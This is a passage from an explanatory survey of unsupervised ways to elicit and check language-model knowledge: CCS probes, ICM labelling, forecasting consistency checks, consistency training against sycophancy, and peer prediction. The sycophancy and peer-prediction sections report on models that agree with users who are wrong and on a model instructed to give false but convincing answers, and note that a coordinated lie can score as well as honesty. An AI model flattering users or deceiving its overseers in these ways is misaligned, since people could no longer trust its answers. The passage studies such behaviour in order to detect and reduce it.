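| Fewer questions | How far the model moves overall | None | Locks it in, but limits damage elsewhere |
| Early stopping | The number of updates | Test labels, if the developer uses them | Limits how dominant it becomes |

Only the tool check adds new evidence about each answer. The other remedies can improve a run or delay its collapse, but they don't correct the model's confident mistakes.

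### When to stop

The best guide to when to stop training is accuracy on a small set of labelled questions similar to the target task. The reward can't be used for this because it rises both before and during collapse. A developer can save a copy of the model every 10 or 20 steps, test each one on the labelled questions, and keep the last copy saved before accuracy began to fall. The interval has to be short because some models fail within 40 steps.

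Without labels, a developer can still watch for specific forms of collapse. Repeated text or a sudden change in answer length suggests that the model is exploiting a confidence reward. To detect coupling, the developer can measure how often the same final answer appears across unrelated questions. If 2% of answers were "1" at the start and 15% are now, a shared preference is probably growing. These signs are worth acting on, but their absence doesn't show that the votes are right.

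It also makes sense to stop when nearly every vote is unanimous. A question with a unanimous vote produces no update under GRPO, so from then on only the few questions still in dispute change the model, and its votes are least reliable on those.

Stopping training when accuracy peaks preserves the general improvement but doesn't undo early mistakes. On the four problems that He and colleagues trained separately, the leading answer had reached 80% to 91% by step 20. When the answers to individual questions matter, the developer should therefore save the starting model's vote counts. If those votes split 40% to 35% between the top two answers, the result is still doubtful even if the trained model now gives the same answer every time.

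## Labelling a dataset by the coherence of its labels

Majority voting labels each question separately, using the most common answer. Other methods label many statements together and look for labels that fit one another. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses one rule of logic, that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), a later method, also uses simple rules, but it mainly tests whether a language model can predict each label from the others.

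### Contrast-consistent search

A language model that imitates people may repeat a misconception even if its activations distinguish the misconception from the truth. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to read the answer from the model's activations instead of its output. Their method, CCS, trains a linear probe without labels.

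For each question, they give the model a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activation at the last token of each. The two activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which has nothing to do with truth. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". The probe then turns each result into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, training minimises the average over all pairs of

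L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would make this term zero, so the loss also has a confidence term, the squared minimum, which is small only when one of the probabilities is close to 0.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. The probe's overall answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85, or yes. If we swap the two outputs, the terms are (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 and 0.2² = 0.04. The loss is still 0.05, but the overall answer is now 0.15, or no.

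CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe with each group taken as the true one and reported the higher accuracy, a choice that needs labels. They also describe how a developer could, in principle, choose without labels, by taking one statement from each group and joining them with "and". One of the two statements must be false, so the joint statement is false too, and the group that CCS puts it in is the false one.

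The 2022 results were encouraging. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly averaged 67.2% after balancing their yes and no answers, and a probe trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%. CCS probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, so they had learned something more general than whether a customer liked a product.

Burns and colleagues also put absurd answers before each question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the extra text may only have disrupted the model's output rather than led it to give answers it internally represented as false. Most of the other models were hardly affected.

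One comparison in the CCS paper raises a doubt about why CCS works. An alternative method finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, then classifies each question by its position along that direction. This method doesn't use the consistency rule, but it scored 70.1%, only about a point less than CCS.

### Other features that satisfy the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can minimise the loss without tracking truth. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its answers in this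 example depend only on whether the number of letters is even.

They extended the proof to probes that are less than certain. Take any probe and, on any set of questions, replace both of its outputs p with 1 − p. The consistency term stays the same. In the original loss the confidence term can change, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and replaced the confidence term with

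min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

With this correction, the loss is 0.02 in both cases. By choosing which questions to reverse, someone can turn any probe into a classifier for any property without increasing the loss.

These proofs don't show that CCS will find the wrong property in practice, because a linear probe can represent only some of the possible classifiers, and training may favour the one for truth. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding a distracting word to prompts that asked the model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. Many of the probes instead identified the added word every time.

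This is odd, because both texts in a pair end with the same word and the probe has to give them opposite answers. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests an explanation. A model may have a direction that represents combinations of features, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Changing "positive" to "negative" then reverses the text's position along that direction, just as it reverses whether the statement is true.

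In another experiment, with a more natural distraction, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees, and then gave her opinion of the review, which the researchers had chosen at random. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. A probe trained on correct labels could still find the sentiment, so the information was present in the activations but less prominent. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the unsupervised probes may have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the final word of the prompt, rather than Alice's opinion.

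Alice's opinion could mislead some probes even when the prompt did not state it. In a task about identifying the topics of texts, the examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she opposed capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would give on new texts about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

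Burns had argued that a model probably has few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model can predict internet text better if it represents what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. Adding more rules of logic would exclude a banana detector but might not exclude the beliefs of a coherent character.

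### Repairs to the probe

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractions before training the probe. They averaged the two activations in each pair, which should cancel whatever differs between the "Yes" and "No" texts, including truth. They then clustered the averages to group similar texts and normalized each cluster separately.

A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose the difference between the "positive" and "negative" activations along some direction is +4 when the prompt ends in "Banana" and −4 when it ends in "Shed". A positive review adds 1 and a negative review subtracts 1, so the differences are 5 and 3 for "Banana" prompts and −3 and −5 for "Shed" prompts. The overall average is zero, so ordinary normalization changes nothing and the sign of the difference depends only on the added word. Subtracting each cluster's average leaves 1 and −1 in both clusters, so the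 sign now depends on the review. If every review in a cluster were positive, though, the subtraction would also remove the sentiment.

On Mistral-7B, cluster normalization raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% when prompts contained random words, and from 56% to 77% when they contained Alice's opinion. Probes trained with labels reached 94% and 85%, respectively. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion interfered with ordinary CCS less than earlier results had suggested, and they could not reproduce the experiment on companies with any of the three models they tried. The distraction problem is real, but its severity depends on the model.

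Cluster normalization didn't help when the prompt's instructions changed. On a dataset of common misconceptions, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with one that described a careful Professor Smith, and normalization made almost no difference to either score. A probe trained on correct labels scored 81% with both prompts. There was no distracting feature to remove, and the researchers say their method doesn't separate what a model knows from what it attributes to a simulated character.

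Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the CCS loss in turn and tested the resulting probes on five datasets. Probes scored 87% to 100% with both terms, 81% to 100% with only the confidence term, and 60% to 70% with only the consistency term. A probe has to use a direction in which the activations vary widely to produce confident answers, so the confidence term steers it towards the most salient features, those that most readily separate the examples in the model's activations. CCS therefore works well when truth is one of those features.

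Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency should be relative. If the activations barely vary in some direction, the two texts in a pair will seem consistent there whatever the direction represents. They instead look for a direction θ in which the sum of the two activations in a pair is small compared with the activations themselves:

minimise ‖θᵀ(X⁺ + X⁻)‖ / ‖θᵀX‖

where X⁺ and X⁻ contain the activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts, and X contains both. This problem has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on random starting values, which had changed the accuracy of CCS by many points on some datasets. The solution also shows whether several directions satisfy the condition about equally well. That is a useful warning, but someone still has to find out which direction, if any, stands for truth.

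### Internal coherence maximization

ICM searches for the labels themselves and doesn't look inside the model. Wen and colleagues start with a base model and a set of unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". They look for the set of true and false labels D with the highest score:

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D)

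Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. To calculate the probability P, the researchers put the other claims and their labels in the prompt and ask the model to label xᵢ. They call the sum mutual predictability. I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α, usually 50, sets the balance between the two parts.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
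2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, and so do claims 3 and 4. The probabilities in this table are invented, and for simplicity all labels in a row have the same probability. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

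| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | 50 × mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the third row don't fit any single idea of harmlessness, so each one is hard to predict from the others. The labels in the second row are coherent but reverse the usual meaning of "harmless". They rank below the first row only because of what the model had already learned about the word's meaning.

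The bottom row has the highest score, even though it breaks the rule twice. A model shown three "true" labels will readily predict a fourth, and with α at 50, a penalty of 4 is too small to offset this. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their algorithm repairs them directly instead of relying on the penalty.

### The search over labels

A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to check. ICM therefore builds up one set step by step:

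1. The algorithm picks a few claims, usually eight, and labels them at random.
2. It picks another claim, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds more probable in light of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the permitted combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it accepts the change with probability exp(−d/T).
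5. It lowers T and returns to step 2.

T is a temperature, borrowed from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts some bad steps early on to avoid getting stuck. It starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 by step 1,000. If a change lowers the summed log-probability by 0.1, and therefore the score by 5, the algorithm accepts it 61% of the time at the start but only 2% at step 1,000. In a test on 128 claims, ICM needed two to four steps per claim.

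The search can correct early mistakes because it returns to claims that already have labels. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. Starting with random labels for every claim worked badly, because the labels were too noisy for the model to learn from.

The resulting pseudo-labels can serve as examples in a prompt or as fine-tuning data. A fine-tuned model can judge a new claim without the rest of the dataset.

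### Results on four tasks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. In GSM8K the model had to judge whether a proposed solution to a school mathematics problem was right, including its reasoning. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions. In Alpaca the model had to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and in the gender task it had to pick out the blog post by a man.

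The table shows accuracy on test examples for each source of training labels, with CCS probes for comparison. The outside labels are the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they are human annotators' judgements.

| Task | Outside labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
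| Author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | not reported |

ICM came within about a point of the correct labels on three tasks. On Alpaca it beat the human labels, but those were noisy because only one annotator labelled each training pair, while the test answers were the majority view of four. The result therefore doesn't show that ICM beats the best labels people could have supplied.

A model might also do well because it tolerates wrong labels. To test this, Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until the labels were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Training examples with these labels led to clearly worse results than ICM's labels did. A random error contradicts the pattern in the other examples, whereas ICM's errors probably follow a pattern the model already has, which makes them less disruptive but also harder to notice.

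Without the rules of logic, ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it nearly always ended up giving every claim the same label.

### A reward model without human labels

The most ambitious experiment used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled 5,000 claims of the form "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B", and Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels. They trained a second reward model on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They then trained one assistant with each reward model, which scored 250,000 attempts at mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks.

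The comparisons were too long to all fit in one prompt, so the researchers used a faster version of ICM. It divides the data into several parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one, and has the model relabel the remaining part. Once it has relabelled every part this way, it repeats the process with the new labels. When two labels conflict, the algorithm keeps the one the model is more confident in and changes the other.

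A separate reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored the two finished assistants equally on average. It scored the one trained without human labels higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

The judge was another Anthropic model and could share some of the first model's preferences, which weakens this result. ICM did less well on RewardBench, which tests reward models directly on comparisons with known answers. The Sonnet reward model trained with ICM averaged 79%, less than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. The gap was large on two difficult parts of the test, where the model trained on human labels scored 66% and most of the others were close to guessing. When people had labelled only 512 comparisons, ICM with 5,000 unlabelled ones did better by 6 points. ICM is therefore most attractive when labels are scarce, and a developer who can afford thousands of good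 ones should probably use them.

People also still have to decide what the labels should mean. Wen and colleagues suggest that people write the principles, ICM uses them to label examples, and people then check whether the model applied them as intended.

### The hidden preference for the sun

ICM can draw out only concepts that are already salient to the model, so it did no better than guessing in a test where the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the poems and Llama 70B judged them.

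The intended labels could be mutually predictable. After a few dozen examples in which the poem with the sun always won, a capable model could probably work out the rule and predict the rest. But the same would be true of a preference for the moon, rhyme or short lines, and nothing in the data favours the sun. The search also starts from eight random labels, which have only a 1 in 256 chance of all agreeing with the hidden rule.

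The same reasoning applies to Alice. If every review came with her opinion, labels that copied it would be very easy to predict from one another. Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar's objection because it requires much more than agreement between a statement and its negation, but it still depends on the intended concept being more salient to the model than competing concepts.

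### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how much of ICM's success simpler methods could reproduce on the same datasets and models. They left out the search for mutually predictable labels and tried other parts of ICM alone or in combination.

**Random examples** are a few claims placed in the prompt with random labels. Even wrong labels can show a base model what the task looks like and how to format the answer. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought accuracy within a point of that achieved with several correct examples. On GSM8K, random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, but never above about 61%, while correct examples reached 68%.

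The model labelled each claim without any examples, and a program then enforced consistency by removing contradictions. When a mathematical question had several answers, the program marked only the one the model was most confident in as true. Fine-tuning on these labels worked almost as well as fine-tuning on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

In bootstrapping, the model first labelled some claims without examples. The researchers put eight of these claims in a prompt, with the model's labels, and had the model label more claims. They then used the newly labelled claims as examples in a longer prompt. Two rounds gave most of the benefit. On GSM8K, one round gave little improvement.

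**Confident bootstrapping** works the same way, but passes on only the labels the model is most confident in. It helped on TruthfulQA in the first round, but over more rounds it was little better than ordinary bootstrapping. On the gender task, bootstrapping with either confident or consistent labels matched prompting with correct labels.

These results suggest that much of ICM's gain comes from showing a base model what the task is and removing contradictions. On these datasets, little is needed to get close to the accuracy that a few thousand correct labels provide. The comparison doesn't prove that the search adds nothing, because Shrivastava and colleagues took ICM's scores from the original paper, whose prompt may have been worse because it ended in a space. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so when text ends in a space, the model is likely to continue with a number.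 Given "The capital of France is" with a space at the end, it continued "1300KM from Spain".

The researchers couldn't settle the matter by running ICM with a better prompt because they had trouble reproducing its results. With the official code and the original settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Others had told them of similar problems. They would have needed correct labels to know when accuracy had peaked and stop the algorithm there.

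They also found a flaw in the use of TruthfulQA. The dataset grouped the answers to each question by their correct label, and the consistency rule used these groups. This gives a model more information than a rule that two different answers can't both be true, which would still let both be false. Suppose a question has four false answers, one absurd and three plausible. A model that recognises only the absurd one as false can label all four correctly, because the grouping reveals that they share a label. Some of the high scores for ICM and for enforced consistency on TruthfulQA may come from this leak. Wen and colleagues deleted the column of correct labels to check their results, but that wouldn't remove the leak if the groups stayed in the file.

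Computing time is another reason to try the simple methods first. Each step of ICM recalculates the probability of every label so far, so labelling n claims takes at least n²/2 runs of the model. That is about 33,000 runs for 256 claims and 3.3 million for 2,560. ICM with Llama 70B took hours to label 256 claims on four H200 chips, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. The faster version of ICM, which Wen and colleagues used for the reward model, avoids this quadratic growth but requires repeated fine-tuning.

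With more than ten times as much training data, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about 10 points, but the simple methods usually didn't improve, and some of their runs collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented the collapse, but accuracy still didn't improve with more data. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test whether ICM has the same limit.

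All of these datasets are also favourable cases. They contain roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, each claim has a definite answer, and no distracting feature is more salient than the truth. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the methods do significantly worse under more realistic conditions.

### Moral judgements

Other researchers have applied ICM to questions on which people often disagree. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used it to label everyday moral claims, for example about whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. On Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' judgements, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for all four models tested. ICM did better than the chat versions of the same models and about as well as fine-tuning on human labels.

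Results varied with the kind of moral question. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on everyday wrongs, but only from 52% to 60% on judging which of two situations was more pleasant. Training data contains a lot about rudeness and theft, so those concepts are probably more salient to the models. Accuracy in all these tests means agreement with the annotators, so a high score shows that a model has learned their moral views, whether or not those views are right. The second benchmark's annotators came mostly from English-speaking countries.

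Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias with 8,094 statements that combine a human right with a group of people, such as "women have the right to equal pay". The base models failed to affirm the right in 12% of cases and the chat models in 10%, compared with 4% for ICM. But the expected answer is always "true", so a method that marked every statement true would make no errors, and mutual predictability favours such uniform labelling. To show that ICM had reduced bias, the test would also need statements that a fair model should reject.

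## Agreement across related questions and across different models

Internal coherence maximization uses rules of logic to choose which statements to label true or false. Similar rules apply to probabilities, so a developer can check forecasts for contradictions before the outcomes are known. A developer can also compare the answers of several models.

### Questions that constrain one another

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested models on groups of questions whose true answers must obey a known rule, even if nobody knows the answers. For example, a football team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup, so a model that gives a team a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

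The method can find mistakes in systems better than any person. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far above human level, estimates each player's chances in a position. Rotating a board without pawns or castling can't change who is winning, but in rare cases it drastically changed Leela's estimate. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when Fluri and colleagues made the suspect's criminal record worse.

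Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation a probability of 0.5. They should add up to 1, so at least one is wrong, but the consistency check doesn't show which. If the right probability for the event is 0.6, the forecast for the negation is too high. If it is 0.5, the forecast for the event is too high. If it is 0.9, both forecasts are badly wrong. In that last case, a model that gave the event 0.1 and its negation 0.9 would be even further from the truth, yet it would pass the check.

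Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured the size of such contradictions in terms of betting. They treated the forecasts as prices and calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them, whatever happened. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

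Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 give a V of about 0.010, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but their V is 0.057, because the same difference matters more when a forecast is close to certainty.

### Inconsistency as a sign of poor forecasting

Paleka and colleagues compared ten checks of this kind with forecasting accuracy. They used eight language models with various prompts and left out combinations that did worse than answering 50% every time. One set of questions came from prediction websites and the other from news articles. The outcomes were known by the time of the analysis, so the researchers could calculate each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts. The table shows how strongly the guaranteed profit correlated with the Brier score for some of the checks.

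| Check | Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Both wordings get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was the best predictor of forecasters' accuracy on the website questions and among the best on the news questions. A model fails this check if, for example, it gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election, a 40% chance of passing a tax law if it wins, and a 30% chance of doing both, since 0.5 × 0.4 is 0.2. The negation check did not predict accuracy on the news questions, where forecasters that contradicted themselves less were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

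Some of the correlation exists because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But the models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their forecasting errors at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional check captured something more specific than general ability. With so few forecasters, all from 2024 or earlier, the exact figures are uncertain. Because they describe differences between forecasters, a developer could use the check to choose between two models, but not to identify which of a model's forecasts to distrust.

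### Adjusting forecasts until they agree

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might improve it. The betting calculation also gives consistent replacements for the original forecasts, changing 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model several related questions and adjusts its forecasts this way. They tried it with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

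The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the system had used, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

The arithmetic may explain why the gain in accuracy is so small. A common score for a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The adjusted pair always has a better total score than the original pair, but only by the guaranteed profit of 0.010. If the event happens, the adjustment has made its forecast worse, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.55, and the overall gain comes from the forecast for the negation. The adjustment uses no information about the event beyond the two original forecasts.

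Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they prompted GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together. Serious contradictions between a forecast and its negation fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%. But serious contradictions on paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and results on a test of Bayes' rule didn't improve.

A model trained directly on these checks could also learn to always answer 50%, which passes the negation and paraphrase checks just as it satisfies the consistency term in CCS. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing checks at random from a large collection, or having an opponent look for ones the model will fail. This would make the checks harder to satisfy without a coherent view of the world.

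### Training on reworded prompts

Consistency can also mean giving the same answer when a prompt contains an irrelevant addition. Language models often agree with the user even when the user is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer as they would have if the user had not given an opinion.

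Each training example starts with a clean prompt, such as "What is 2+2?" with the options 5 and 4. The wrapped version adds that the user likes the answer 5. The model answers the clean prompt, and its response y becomes a pseudo-label for the wrapped prompt. Training then minimises

L = −log π(y | wrapped prompt)

This is ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own answers. Chua and colleagues had introduced it as bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). Irpan and colleagues also tried activation consistency training (ACT), which ignores the response and minimises the average of

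‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

where h is an activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the matching activation in the original model. They applied this only to the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on every token made the model behave erratically.

The researchers tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and how accurate it was when the user suggested nothing.

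| Model | Avoids the suggestion: before | After BCT | After ACT | Accuracy: before | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Both methods made the two Gemma models much less sycophantic, while Gemini, which was already fairly resistant, changed little. Taking the pseudo-labels from the model itself mattered. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

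This objective can't correct the answers to clean prompts, because those answers are its targets. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right when nobody suggests an answer. Perfect consistency training would keep it at 80 whatever the user suggested, so the model would repeat its 20 mistakes even when the user suggested the right answer. An earlier method left out the questions that a model got wrong, but identifying them required correct labels.

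The sycophancy test has a related gap because its users always suggested wrong answers. A model that had learned to reject every suggestion would get a perfect score. Also testing it with correct suggestions would reveal this. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to ignore too much, and that their tests for this were not exhaustive.

Consistency training is therefore suitable when a model's first answer is good but users can talk the model out of it. Voting over rephrased questions, by contrast, uses several wordings to choose the answer.

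### Peer prediction

A second model could provide the outside evidence that these methods lack. It could judge the first model's answers directly, but a weak judge may accept a convincing false answer. Peer prediction, which economists developed for surveys and reviews, instead rewards an answer for helping to predict what someone else will say, so nobody has to judge which answer is right.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question separately. Another model, the expert, then estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The score for participant s is

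S(s) = Σ [log P(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log P(Aₜ)]

Here Aₛ is the participant's own answer, Aₜ is the answer the expert is trying to predict, and the sum runs over the other participants and all the experts. The experts supply the probabilities. ICM also measures how well some labels predict others, but it searches for the best set of labels, whereas peer prediction scores each participant.

Suppose the question is why a bridge collapsed, and Bob has blamed corrosion. Without help, the expert gives Bob's answer a probability of 0.10. The table shows how three possible answers from Alice would change that probability.

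| Alice's answer | Probability of Bob's answer after reading it | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed account of rust in the cables | 0.40 | ln(0.40/0.10) = 1.39 |
| "There are many possible causes" | 0.10 | 0 |
| A convincing story about an earthquake | 0.05 | ln(0.05/0.10) = −0.69 |

In practice, the expert receives three earlier questions with both participants' answers before predicting, which show how Bob usually writes and how his answers relate to Alice's. Unlike majority voting, the method also works on long texts.

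### When honesty pays

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which means that no participant can expect to gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof assumes that each participant privately holds an answer, and that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how these answers tend to occur together. The experts report their probabilities honestly because a separate score rewards accurate predictions.

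A yes-or-no example shows how this works. Suppose Alice and Bob each believe "yes" half the time and agree on 80% of questions, and the expert knows this. If both are honest, Alice's expected score is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

If Alice alone reports the opposite of what she believes, her answers match Bob's only 20% of the time, and her expected score falls to −0.64. She also can't gain by being vague, because the honest score equals the mutual information between the two private answers, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and altering her answer can't increase it.

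But if Alice and Bob both reverse their answers, they again agree 80% of the time and Alice's expected score returns to 0.19. Round-trip translation failed to detect the red–blue swap for the same reason. Honesty is an equilibrium with the highest score, but a coordinated lie may be one too.

Honesty here also means reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is true. If both participants believe the same myth, one who repeats it helps the expert predict the other's answer and earns a good score.

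The assumption of shared beliefs is unrealistic for models with different training. A second theorem drops it, but requires that the participants' and experts' beliefs come from one population, that those beliefs don't differ without limit, and that there are many participants and experts. Honesty is then within ε of the best strategy, with a probability of 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and of experts are both at least

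(16K/ε) · ln(K/ε + |A|/δ)

where K measures how much the beliefs vary and |A| is the number of possible answers. With K at 2, four possible answers, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, this requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. The method may work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Experiments with deceptive models

The main training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants and SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller, as the expert. One participant had instructions to give false but convincing answers. The researchers took 37,079 questions from existing tests and hid the correct answers.

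Researchers first made a model less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score, which restored most of the lost accuracy. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge restored less.

The result shows that the score can favour honest answers over lies, even with a very weak expert. It doesn't show that peer prediction teaches a model anything new, and training an undamaged model this way made little difference. Three of the four participants were honest copies of the same model, so most answers came from a source that was already fairly reliable.

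In a separate test, the researchers measured how well the scores distinguished honest from deceptive participants. Peer prediction tended to work better when the expert was much smaller than the participants. The researchers' explanation is that a capable expert can work out the likely answer by itself, while a weak one relies on the answer it is shown, so a false answer harms its prediction more.

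The detailed results are less regular than this explanation suggests. They vary with the choice of expert, and the expert's size alone predicts them poorly. The honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B outscored the deceptive copy on 78.5% of questions when the expert was SmolLM-360M, 44.3% (worse than guessing) when it was Qwen2.5-3B, and 74.1% when it was Qwen2.5-7B itself.

Detecting lies is also easier than detecting honest mistakes. The next table shows how strongly the scores correlated with whether an answer was correct. Such correlations are usually low when one variable has only two values, here correct or incorrect, so comparing the columns is more informative than looking at the individual values.

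| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
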